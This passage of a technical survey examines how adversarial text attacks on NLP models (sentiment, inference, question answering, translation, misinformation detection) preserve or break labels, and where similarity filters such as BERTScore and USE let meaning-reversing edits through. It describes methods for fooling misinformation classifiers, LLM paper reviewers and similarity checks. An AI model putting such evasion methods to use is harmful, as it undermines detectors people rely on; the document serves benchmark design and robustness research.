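In sentiment analysis, an edit must preserve the opinion. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack that failed to do this by changing "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a film review. The paper therefore used stricter general limits, including a 25% cap on the rise in perplexity, and a user study then confirmed that the remaining edits preserved the label.

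Words that strengthen or weaken an opinion also matter, but how much depends on the labels. Changing "very good" to "fairly good" keeps a review positive, but could lower the correct rating by a star if the task is to predict a rating from one to five. In one edit by Alzantot and colleagues, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot". This keeps the direction and strength of the opinion, but together with a few other replacements it made the classifier label the review positive.

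A simple safeguard is to ban replacements of words listed in a sentiment dictionary. The ban would still allow most replacements, since *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that only 16% to 23% of the words replaced by human and automatic attackers had a sentiment value. But it would block good edits such as "terrible" to "horrific", and it would miss edits that replace a neutral word with an insult. Comparing the sentiment of the old and new words avoids both problems, except where a word's sentiment depends on context, as with "unpredictable", which is praise for a thriller but not for a car's brakes.

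Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, replaced the usual similarity threshold with a filter that takes context into account. They fine-tuned a masked language model on the task's training texts, with the correct label in front of each one. The model can then estimate how likely a phrase is in a text of each class. For a new phrase b in a text with label y, the filter computes

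$$R = \frac{L(b \mid y)}{\max_{y' \neq y} L(b \mid y')}$$

where L multiplies the probabilities of the words in the phrase. The attack may use the phrase only if R is at least 1, meaning that it is at least as likely under the original label as under any other.

Suppose the original review is negative and the attack proposes "utterly dull". With invented probabilities, L might be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 for the negative class and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the positive class. R is then 10, so the phrase passes. For "utterly charming", L might be 0.00004 for the negative class and 0.0008 for the positive class. R is then 0.05, so the filter rejects the phrase.

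In human evaluations, this attack preserved labels better than attacks that used sentence similarity. The filter allows factual changes that don't affect the class, which suits a benchmark that only needs correct labels. But it learns from the same kind of data as the victim model and can pick up the same false associations. If most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, both models may treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review. The filter may reject the edits that would expose the victim model's mistake.

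Attacks that train a network to write the edited text can discourage real changes of sentiment during training. The generator in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) tended to produce texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the opposite class. The study therefore changed the generator's target from 100% positive to, for example, 60% positive and 40% negative. This favours borderline texts but does not check how a reader would interpret their sentiment.

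### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. As *AdvEntuRe* (2018) defines the labels, the premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, and contradicts it if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true. Otherwise the pair is neutral.

In natural language inference, a small edit to the premise can remove the evidence for the hypothesis. "A white dog is running through the snow" entails "A dog is outdoors". If an attack changes "dog" to "animal" in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows, because the animal could be a fox. The same replacement in the hypothesis preserves the entailment, because every dog is an animal. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference, because it gives two sentences the same score in either order.

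The definitions determine which edits are safe when a sentence becomes more specific ("animal" to "dog") or more general ("dog" to "animal"):

| Original label | Premise more specific | Premise more general | Hypothesis more specific | Hypothesis more general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Safe | Can change the label | Can change the label | Safe |
| Contradiction | Safe | Can change the label | Safe | Can change the label |
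| Neutral | Can change the label | Safe | Can change the label | Can change the label |

Most attacks follow a simpler rule and edit only the hypothesis. Alzantot and colleagues did so in 2018, and Morris described it as standard practice two years later. This keeps the premise fixed, so a reader only has to check whether the new hypothesis has the same relation to it. It also prevents separate edits to the two sentences from making their meanings diverge.

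Editing only the hypothesis leaves an attack few words to change. The hypotheses that Alzantot and colleagues attacked averaged nine words, so their limit of 25% allowed about two changes. Their attack succeeded on 70% of the premise-hypothesis pairs, compared with 97% of film reviews, where the limit was 20% of a much longer text. They attribute the gap to sentence length. A benchmark built this way also doesn't test whether a model handles reworded evidence.

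Lei and colleagues instead edited whichever sentence was longer. On MNLI, that is usually the premise, since premises average 23 words and hypotheses 11. Two benchmarks that each edit "one sentence" of an MNLI pair may therefore test different things, so their reports need to specify which sentence was edited.

Edits restricted to the hypothesis can still be invalid. In one example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and Morris's antonym attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The correct label changes from entailment to contradiction, and the victim model predicts the new label correctly. But the two hypotheses have a USE similarity of 0.93, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the edit.

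An edit can also change the meaning of the hypothesis without changing the label. In an example from *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019), the premise describes three dogs, and the attack changes "There are four dogs" to "There are five dogs". Both hypotheses contradict the premise, so the edit is valid for this task.

Some additions lower a text's similarity to the original without changing its label. For example, some AdvGLUE items add a statement such as "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis. Because the statement is always true, it cannot affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

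### Duplicate questions

A random web link at the end of a review doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. But if the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, a link at the end of one may make readers think it asks about something else. Wang and colleagues left such distractors out of AdvGLUE's duplicate-question task because they may affect the similarity being labeled.

Similarity thresholds have a related weakness here. If an edit preserved a question's meaning exactly, its duplicates would remain duplicates, but a threshold only ensures that the new question is close to the old one. Suppose two duplicate questions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and an attack edits one of them with a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the original. In the worst case, the two angles add up, and the similarity between the edited question and the other one falls to

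$$2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$$

A benchmark builder should compare the edited question with both its original version and the other question in the pair, and ask readers to judge the new pair.

### Question answering

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to the end of the passage and left the original text and the question unchanged. An edited example is valid if the added sentence does not contradict the correct answer.

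In one passage, John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". It shares words with the question but is about another game, so the correct answer is still Elway. The model under test answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

Their main method, AddSent, writes such sentences in four steps:

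1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If it can't change any words, it leaves the item alone.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
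4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, and three others remove sentences that are ungrammatical or conflict with the real answer.

Step 1 must change the question's meaning for the item to be valid, whereas a synonym attack must preserve meaning. If Step 1 only paraphrased the question, adding a fake answer would give the passage two conflicting answers. This happened in one of 100 items that Jia and Liang checked, where the method replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The filter has to compare the added sentence with the question. A similarity threshold on the whole passage would not help, because the original text is all still there.

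The position of the added sentence also matters, because in the middle of a passage it could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Jia and Liang avoided the beginning because readers expect a topic sentence there.

AddSent cut the average F1 score of sixteen models, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop occurs because AddSent tries up to five sentences per item and keeps the worst result, which also counts ordinary mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence per item, people scored 89.2. When people got an item wrong only after the addition, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

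### Translation and other generated text

A translation system has no fixed set of labels, and its output should change if the meaning of the input does. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires an edit to preserve the meaning of the source text but destroy the meaning of the translation.

Let s_src be the similarity between the original and edited source sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between the system's original translation and a human reference translation, and t′ the similarity between the new translation and the same reference. The relative loss in the output is

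$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0, \frac{t - t'}{t}\right)$$

and the attack succeeds if

$$S = s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$$

An attack succeeds when S is above 1, which means the output has lost a larger share of its similarity than the input has. Suppose an edited source has a similarity of 0.80 to the original, and the edit lowers the translation's score from 0.60 to 0.45. The relative loss is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so S is 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 and the attack succeeds. If the source similarity were 0.70, S would be 0.95 and the attack would fail.

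For example, three misspellings in a French sentence about lawsuits reduced its English translation to the fragment "de plus." The source similarity was 0.809 and the relative loss was 0.841, for a total of 1.65.

Michel and colleagues measured similarity with chrF, which counts short sequences of characters that two texts share. It agreed with human ratings of edited French sentences better than two other translation measures, with a correlation of 0.586 compared with 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. They then compared three ways to change three words per sentence. These averages are for one French-to-English system:

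| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss in output | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| The word's ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged both the output and the input most. Only letter swaps gave an average above 1. A character-based measure may favour misspellings, and under METEOR the nearest-neighbour edits had the higher source similarity for Czech and German, but not for French.

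The formula can also miss errors. After misspellings were added to "C'était en Juillet 1969", the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The new translation lost the month, but the recorded loss was zero because it matched the reference, "This is from July, 1969", at least as well as the old one had. Most readers of French would understand the misspelled sentence, but its source similarity was only 0.545, because a few swapped letters lower chrF more in a short sentence than in a long one.

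Because S is a sum, a large loss in the output can make up for a badly distorted input. An edit with a source similarity of 0.5 succeeds if the relative loss is 0.6. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, which also lets a benchmark builder set a separate minimum for source similarity. They found that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity had a chrF above 0.78. A threshold of 0.78 would wrongly reject about a tenth of such pairs, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how many bad edits it would accept.

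The method extends to other tasks with a different measure of the output. For classification, the loss would be 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. S would then exceed 1 whenever the label changed, unless the source similarity was zero, so Michel and colleagues say the success threshold must change too.

### Misinformation detection

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that detect unreliable content. It covers biased news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They found no clear way to set a similarity threshold that guarantees an unchanged label in such subtle tasks, so they multiply three scores instead:

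$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic} \times \text{character}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it does not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural network that rates how close two sentences are in meaning and whose training data included contradictions. The character score uses Levenshtein distance:

$$\text{character} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

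In one propaganda item, an attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", and the classifier no longer detected propaganda. The change takes six character edits in a 131-character sentence, so the character score is 1 − 6/131 = 0.954. If BLEURT gave a semantic score of 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.954 = 0.76. The edit changes the logic of the sentence, since "despite" introduces a concession and "given" introduces a reason, but the loaded word "hysteria" remains, so the propaganda label arguably still applies.

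Averaging this product over all items, with failed attacks counted as zero, combines success rate and edit quality into one number. An attack that succeeds on every text with a similarity product of 0.4 gets the same average as one that succeeds on half the texts with a product of 0.8. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which also uses BODEGA, notes that the three scores can be interpreted separately.

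*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tested how well the score agrees with human judgment. Six teams attacked three classifiers on five kinds of misinformation. For fact checking, readers compared the originals with 100 edits from each team that had fooled a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks. Two readers judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements.

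The table gives the results for this one setting. The last column is a rough estimate of the success rate after filtering: the share of changed decisions multiplied by the share of edits that preserved the meaning.

| Team | Main kinds of edit | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Meaning preserved | Filtered success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replaced and deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
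| OpenFact | Replaced words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Changed letters, replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores had the lowest filtered success. The semantic scores, 0.84 for TextTrojaners and 0.89 for SINAI, did little to indicate this. The official ranking, which averaged BODEGA scores over all 15 settings, also put OpenFact first (0.746) and SINAI last (0.351).

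Przybyła, Wu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to names, places and dates. Changing 1990 to 1991 alters one character and can make a true claim false. BODEGA also lets attacks edit both the claim and the evidence, which inference tasks don't usually allow, so an attack can change the facts in either.

However, the readers judged whether the meaning had changed, not whether the evidence still supported or refuted the claim. A new date in an irrelevant part of the evidence changes the meaning but not the correct label, so the share of edits with a correct label may be higher than the table suggests. A builder could prevent many of the harmful edits by prohibiting changes to names, numbers, dates and places, but this would not catch an added "not" or a changed verb.

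*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the TextTrojaners attack, BeamAttack, in more detail. It uses a masked language model to suggest replacements, can also delete words, and explores several partly edited versions at once. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 99%, but in the detailed results the rate ranges from 80% for rumours with BERT to 100% in several other settings. BODEGA scores range from 0.45 for propaganda with RoBERTa to 0.90 for biased news with a recurrent network.

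In the human evaluation, 63% of BeamAttack's edits changed the meaning and another 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model caused many of the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. BeamAttack also chooses among its successful edits by BLEURT score, so its semantic score in BODEGA, which also uses BLEURT, is not an independent check.

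### When form decides the label

In BODEGA's biased-news task, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion labeled each article by the reputation of its source, and the classifier has to recognise the writing style of unreliable outlets. Rewording an article doesn't change its source, but it can remove that style. A paraphrase that keeps every fact may therefore leave even a careful reader with no basis for the original label.

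Preserving meaning can be the wrong requirement when a task is about form, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing "compare" to "compares" keeps the meaning but makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the correct answer changes. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, but the sentence is still grammatical and the correct answer stays the same.

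When the task is to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a grammar checker that rejects new errors preserves the label only for grammatical sentences. A synonym can accidentally correct an ungrammatical one. For example, replacing "arrived" with "reached" in "She arrived the station" fixes the grammar and barely changes the meaning. The filter therefore also has to check that the original error is still there.

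When the task is to classify texts by the period in which they were written, as in the "wherefore" example from Morris and colleagues, a replacement word has to belong to the same period as the original. A dictionary with dated word senses could enforce this, unlike a similarity threshold.

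## Where similarity filters fail

Similarity scores mostly reflect how much the wording has changed, which can be a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Changing a word or two is usually enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, while paraphrasing it usually means replacing most of the words, so the reversal can score higher than the paraphrase.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied software that uses sentence-embedding cosines to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. In one set of test texts, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its combined vocabulary with the original, while a complete rewrite that kept the meaning shared only 6%. One system required a cosine of at least 0.60 and accepted all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of these edits changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a cosine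 of 0.96.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores of harmful and faithful edits overlapped almost completely. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the 15 faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data itself, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on harmful edits and on faithful ones) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test sets are small, however, and only one annotator labeled them.

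### Antonyms get similar vectors

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trace the problem with antonyms to how encoders learn. Like ordinary word embeddings, BERT and USE learn largely from context, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. USE, for example, learns partly by predicting a sentence from its neighbours. It gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" instead of "bad" gives 0.89.

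In one example from TextFooler's released output, a film review calls a director's portrayal of modern women "just unthinkable", and the attack changes this to "just imaginable". TextFooler draws its candidate words from counter-fitted embeddings, which separate most dictionary antonyms, but this pair passed both the word and sentence similarity thresholds.

Antonyms still get through in recent work. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, attacked language models that review scientific papers. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". They describe such word replacements as preserving the meaning, but a paper about explicit relations has a different subject.

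Chiang and Lee tested USE more systematically. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG-News items and replaced between one and ten of them with a single type of word, such as synonyms or antonyms. Average similarity for antonyms stayed close to that for synonyms, and the score ranges overlapped heavily. Even replacements with random common words kept similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. These scores came from 15-word windows. Whole texts scored even higher, and other sentence encoders behaved similarly.

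BERTScore has the same weakness. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested the three measures on translations with altered sentiment and concluded that BERTScore does not adequately capture when a word is changed to its exact opposite. BERTScore gave much lower scores to nonsense translations, so a filter based on it can reject garbled text and still accept reversals of meaning.

Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) had the same problem in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* when they grouped 15 million Turkish words and phrases into sets of synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites apart, so they trained a separate classifier to sort pairs into synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms (different members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog"). Its average F1 score across the three classes was 90%. A benchmark builder could use a classifier like this to check each replaced word, although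 it would not detect a synonym that doesn't fit the sentence.

An auditor can test a filter for this problem by choosing one word in each of a sample of original sentences and replacing it once with a synonym and once with an antonym. If the antonym often scores as high as the synonym, no threshold will separate them. Looking up the replaced words in a dictionary of antonyms is quicker, but it will probably miss looser opposites such as "unthinkable" and "imaginable".

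### Negations, numbers and names

Adding "not" or changing a digit leaves almost all of a sentence intact. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested whether BERTScore and other measures detect such errors. For each original sentence, they prepared a paraphrase and a copy with one planted error, such as a negation or a wrong number, name or pronoun. A measure passes if it scores the paraphrase higher than the copy with the error.

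For example, in one original, trade has increased to more than "$100 billion" a year. The paraphrase writes the amount in words, and the faulty copy changes it to "$814 billion". The table shows how often each measure scored the paraphrase higher than the faulty copy. Guessing would give 50%. The first column also includes fluency errors, such as misspellings and jumbled words.

| Measure | All errors | Errors of meaning only |
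|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 48.3% | 46.9% |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Inference model, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% |
| Inference model, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% |

The last two measures come from models trained on natural language inference. Each one estimates the probability of entailment in each direction between the two texts and averages the results. They did little better than chance on fluency errors, but this matters less for a filter that only needs to preserve meaning.

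BERTScore can rate an edit that changes the meaning slightly higher than a good paraphrase. For a sentence about President George W. Bush, a good paraphrase scored 0.980, and a copy that changed "he" to "she" scored 0.982. The RoBERTa inference model scored them 0.951 and 0.000, respectively.

BERTScore does much better on DEMETR, an easier test built from translations with planted errors. There, BERTScore and similar measures mostly chose correctly more than 95% of the time. DEMETR is easier because it compares each translation with a damaged copy of itself, so the error is the only difference between them. In Chen and Eger's test, the faulty text looks more like the original than the good text does, which is closer to a filter's task when a benchmark includes paraphrases. If all the edits are single-word replacements, the valid ones also keep most of the wording, and BERTScore's accuracy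 is probably between the two results.

BLEURT, which provides the semantic score in the BODEGA benchmark, also reacts weakly to small changes in facts. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports how sensitive the BLEURT-20 version is to each type of error in DEMETR. Its sensitivity was 0.81 for an unrelated translation, 0.15 for a negation, 0.09 for an antonym and 0.05 for a changed number. Lowercasing the whole sentence had a larger effect (0.08) than changing the number.

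Negation gets the most attention, but it may not be the worst case. Frias compared faithful rewrites with four kinds of harmful edit. The table gives the chance that the faithful rewrite has the higher cosine, in two sets of texts written separately:

| Harmful edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
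| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The sets contained only 26 and 30 harmful edits, so the exact values are uncertain. But cosine similarity nearly always scored edits that changed a quantity or weakened an obligation higher than faithful rewrites. Its results for negation were close to chance.

A program can find many of these errors without a similarity model by lining up the two texts and flagging any edit that adds, removes or changes a negation, number, name or modal verb such as "must". Besides negation, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists changes to which noun an adjective describes and to who does what to whom. These changes can leave the words themselves the same, as in "The old dog bit the man" and "The dog bit the old man", so the program also has to compare word order.

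### One bad word in a long text

BERTScore averages the similarities of matched tokens, so many good matches can hide a bad one. Suppose a text has 12 tokens. An attack replaces one with an antonym that has a similarity of 0.80 to the original word, and the other 11 match at 0.97 because the edit slightly shifts their embeddings. These numbers are illustrative. Precision, recall and F1 are then all

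$$\frac{11 \times 0.97 + 0.80}{12} = 0.956$$

With a threshold of 0.933, the edit passes easily. To fail, the new word would need a similarity s low enough that

$$\frac{11 \times 0.97 + s}{12} < 0.933 \quad \Rightarrow \quad s < 0.53$$

The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the filter weakens:

| Tokens in the text | Score with the antonym at 0.80 | Similarity below which the edit fails |
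|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.956 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.963 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.967 | −0.88 |

In a 50-token text, almost any single replacement would pass the filter. Even in a 12-token text, a similarity below 0.53 is unlikely with RoBERTa-large. Two unrelated English sentences average a raw score of about 0.83 with that model, so even an unrelated word will usually have a match well above 0.53.

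Sentence encoders have a similar weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the SONAR encoder and a 44-word sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the reversal scored higher than the harmless addition.

Recent measurements also show that word replacements can get high BERTScores. Lin and colleagues report averages of 0.989 for TextFooler and 0.983 for BERT-Attack, the attack that changed "implicit" to "explicit". These averages cover only the sentences that had changed. Scores for the whole papers would probably have been even higher, because the unchanged sentences would match almost perfectly.

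Evidence that short texts score lower is less clear. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) added words to texts to trigger false alarms in attack detectors. The edited texts had BERTScores of about 0.80 on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, which Rusert attributes to their length. But another dataset of short film reviews scored 0.94 to 0.97. The two datasets have almost the same average length, 20 and 21 words, so length can't explain the gap. IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, also scored 0.94 to 0.97. The attack may add more words to longer texts, which would offset the effect of length, but this doesn't explain the low SST-2 scores either.

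A benchmark builder can measure the effect of text length by making one-word edits in texts of different lengths and plotting the scores. If nearly every edit of a long text passes, whatever the new word is, the changes are being lost in the average. BERTScore calculates the best match for each token before averaging, so the builder can also set a minimum for the lowest token similarity. This removes the effect of length, but it will not separate an antonym from a synonym if both have a similarity of 0.80 to the original word.

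### Valid rewrites with low scores

The same dependence on wording also makes filters reject valid edits. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore gave a correct translation a low score because it failed to match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres". An attack that converts units to test whether a model handles them correctly would lose valid edits this way.

Changes of style lower the score much more. Lin and colleagues also rewrote sentences from papers in the style of the Bible, and the rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.856. Pairs of human-written reviews averaged 0.847 when they were about different papers and 0.840 when they were about the same paper. The rewrites, which were intended to keep the meaning, therefore scored only slightly higher than reviews of different papers.

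The 0.856 average doesn't show how many of the rewrites were valid. Lin and colleagues say the rewrites largely preserve meaning, but they base this on the scores and on examples, and a change to biblical style could easily distort a technical sentence. A threshold of 0.90 would reject most of these rewrites whether or not they were valid, leaving few style changes in the benchmark.

Small typos can also score lower than replaced words. An attack that inserts punctuation into words, as in "c&onjunction", changed less than 1% of the characters in the affected sentences and had an average BERTScore of 0.975. TextFooler changed about 8% of the characters and averaged 0.989. A threshold of 0.98 would reject the average punctuation edit and accept the average word replacement, although a reader can easily ignore a stray "&". The score probably drops because the extra character splits the word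 into unfamiliar tokens with no good match in the original.

Chen and Eger compared two sets of paraphrases and found that the measures were between 2 and 15 percentage points less accurate on the set whose wording differed more from the original. The inference models lost only about 2 points.

Frias found that the best cosine thresholds for edits that keep most of the wording and edits that replace it differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and the task. An obvious remedy is to use a separate threshold for each group, but a filter that combined the cosine with the share of words the two texts had in common did not generalize. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.750 on the texts used to fit it to 0.533 on texts written separately. The relation between wording and meaning also differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of the combined vocabulary with their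 originals in the first set, and 6% to 79% in the second.

Valid edits that the filter wrongly rejects are easy to overlook because they never reach the benchmark. To find them, benchmark builders can keep all rejected edits, sort them by how many words they share with the original, and have someone read those that share the fewest. If many of these are good paraphrases, the filter is measuring wording rather than meaning.

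### Attacks on the similarity models

An attack tries many edits, so it can find errors in the filter that are rare in ordinary text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for edits that damage a text but leave its BERTScore high. One edit changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" and raised the score by 0.28%. Another changed "a 44 year old" to "an 44 year old" and raised it by 0.37%. The scores could rise because BERTScore compared the texts with a separate reference. A filter uses the original as the reference, so an edit can only lower the score from 1, but changing a number may still lower it only slightly.

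The study then turned some of these edits into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset. The rules caused BERTScore errors on only some of the texts. A fixed list of test errors can therefore miss weaknesses that a search would find, because the search adapts the edit to each text.

Morris uses the term "second-order adversarial example" for an edit that fools the similarity model, whether or not it also fools the victim model. The comparison of synonym and antonym attacks described earlier measures how easily a search can find such edits.

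Lowering the threshold lets more of both attacks succeed. Morris plots the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack and measures the area under the curve. Dividing by the highest success rate of each attack gives the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic (ACCS):

$$\text{ACCS} = \frac{\text{area under the curve}}{\text{highest synonym success} \times \text{highest antonym success}}$$

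If the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 70% and 30%, ACCS is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A perfect filter scores 1, because every synonym attack that can succeed does so before any antonym attack. A filter that lets all the antonym attacks through first scores 0.

In the nine tests, ACCS ranged from 0.383 to 0.730 with USE and from 0.290 to 0.590 with BERTScore. USE scored higher in every test, although BERTScore had done better on the paraphrase datasets with high word overlap. One reason for this difference is that ACCS also depends on what each attack can find, and with USE more synonym attacks and fewer antonym attacks succeeded.

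The antonym attack had to replace at least three words, which may also have favoured USE. BERTScore compares tokens separately, so an attack can look for three antonyms that each have a close match and lower the average only slightly. A USE vector depends on the whole text, and several reversals may move it further. But changing a single word, such as "best" to "worst", is often enough to make an edit invalid, and the experiment did not test single-word edits.

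Morris's conclusion that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint is too strong for film reviews, where one of the comparisons was almost a tie. The paper's suggestion that most successful attacks on classifiers are genuine also does not follow from its evidence, which is that the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given threshold. WordNet lists antonyms for relatively few words, so many texts may not contain three words that the antonym attack can replace, and some of the synonym edits will be invalid.

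An auditor can look for this kind of exploitation by rescoring the accepted edits with a measure the search did not use. In the search against BERTScore, several other measures fell sharply while BERTScore hardly moved. The auditor can also have readers compare edits found by the search with random edits that have the same scores. If readers reject more of the edits from the search, the attack is exploiting the filter's mistakes.

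### Encoders trained to separate opposites

Herel and colleagues argue that a better encoder can solve the antonym problem without the very strict thresholds of Morris and colleagues, which prevented most attacks from succeeding. Their Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) combines seven small text classifiers, each trained on labeled data for a different task, such as sentiment, emotion or natural language inference. It averages their sentence vectors and compares the averages by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.95. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so SPE gives the two film sentences a similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for "good" and "tasty".

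They ran TextFooler with SPE, USE and BERTScore as the sentence filter. Five readers rated 100 edits from each combination for similarity of meaning. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the filtered success rate, which counts only edits that the readers, on average, judged similar to the original.

| Dataset | SPE | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3% → 30.7% | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% |
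| Hate-speech tweets | 65.6% → 45.9% | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% |
| Short film reviews | 89.0% → 61.4% | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% |
| Yelp | 87.4% → 36.7% | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% |

SPE had the highest filtered success rate on all four datasets. The attack success rates are fairly similar, so SPE gained this advantage by leading the attack to better edits, not simply by allowing more of them. But many invalid edits still got through. Herel and colleagues call the drop from attack success rate to filtered success rate minimal for SPE, yet the rate falls by more than half on Yelp and offensive tweets.

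The readers' ratings also don't show that USE is generally better than BERTScore. The two were nearly equal on three datasets, and BERTScore was clearly ahead on hate speech. The results may differ because TextFooler, unlike Morris's antonym attack, can change a single word.

SPE's training data overlaps with some of the tests. One of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on SST-2, and the largest improvement is on Yelp. A filter and a victim model trained on similar data can share false associations, as happened with the filter by Lei and colleagues. But SPE also did better on both sets of tweets, even though none of its classifiers was trained to detect offensive language or hate speech.

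SPE's results also depend on which classifiers it uses. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 and kept the combination that worked best on 400 edits with human ratings. Adding others made the results worse. A classifier can learn to separate formal English from slang, for example, without learning to tell opposites apart. Classifying sentiment and emotion also rarely requires separating 1990 from 1991, so SPE may be a poor filter for fact checking.

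Anschütz and colleagues show how narrow the benefit of such training can be. They started with an encoder called MPNet and trained it on sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased, along with some rated translations. The table gives its sensitivity to errors in DEMETR, on which an unrelated translation has a value of about 1:

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
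| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Changed number | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Changed name | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Training made the encoder far more sensitive to negation and somewhat more sensitive to antonyms, but hardly affected its response to numbers. It became less sensitive to changed names.

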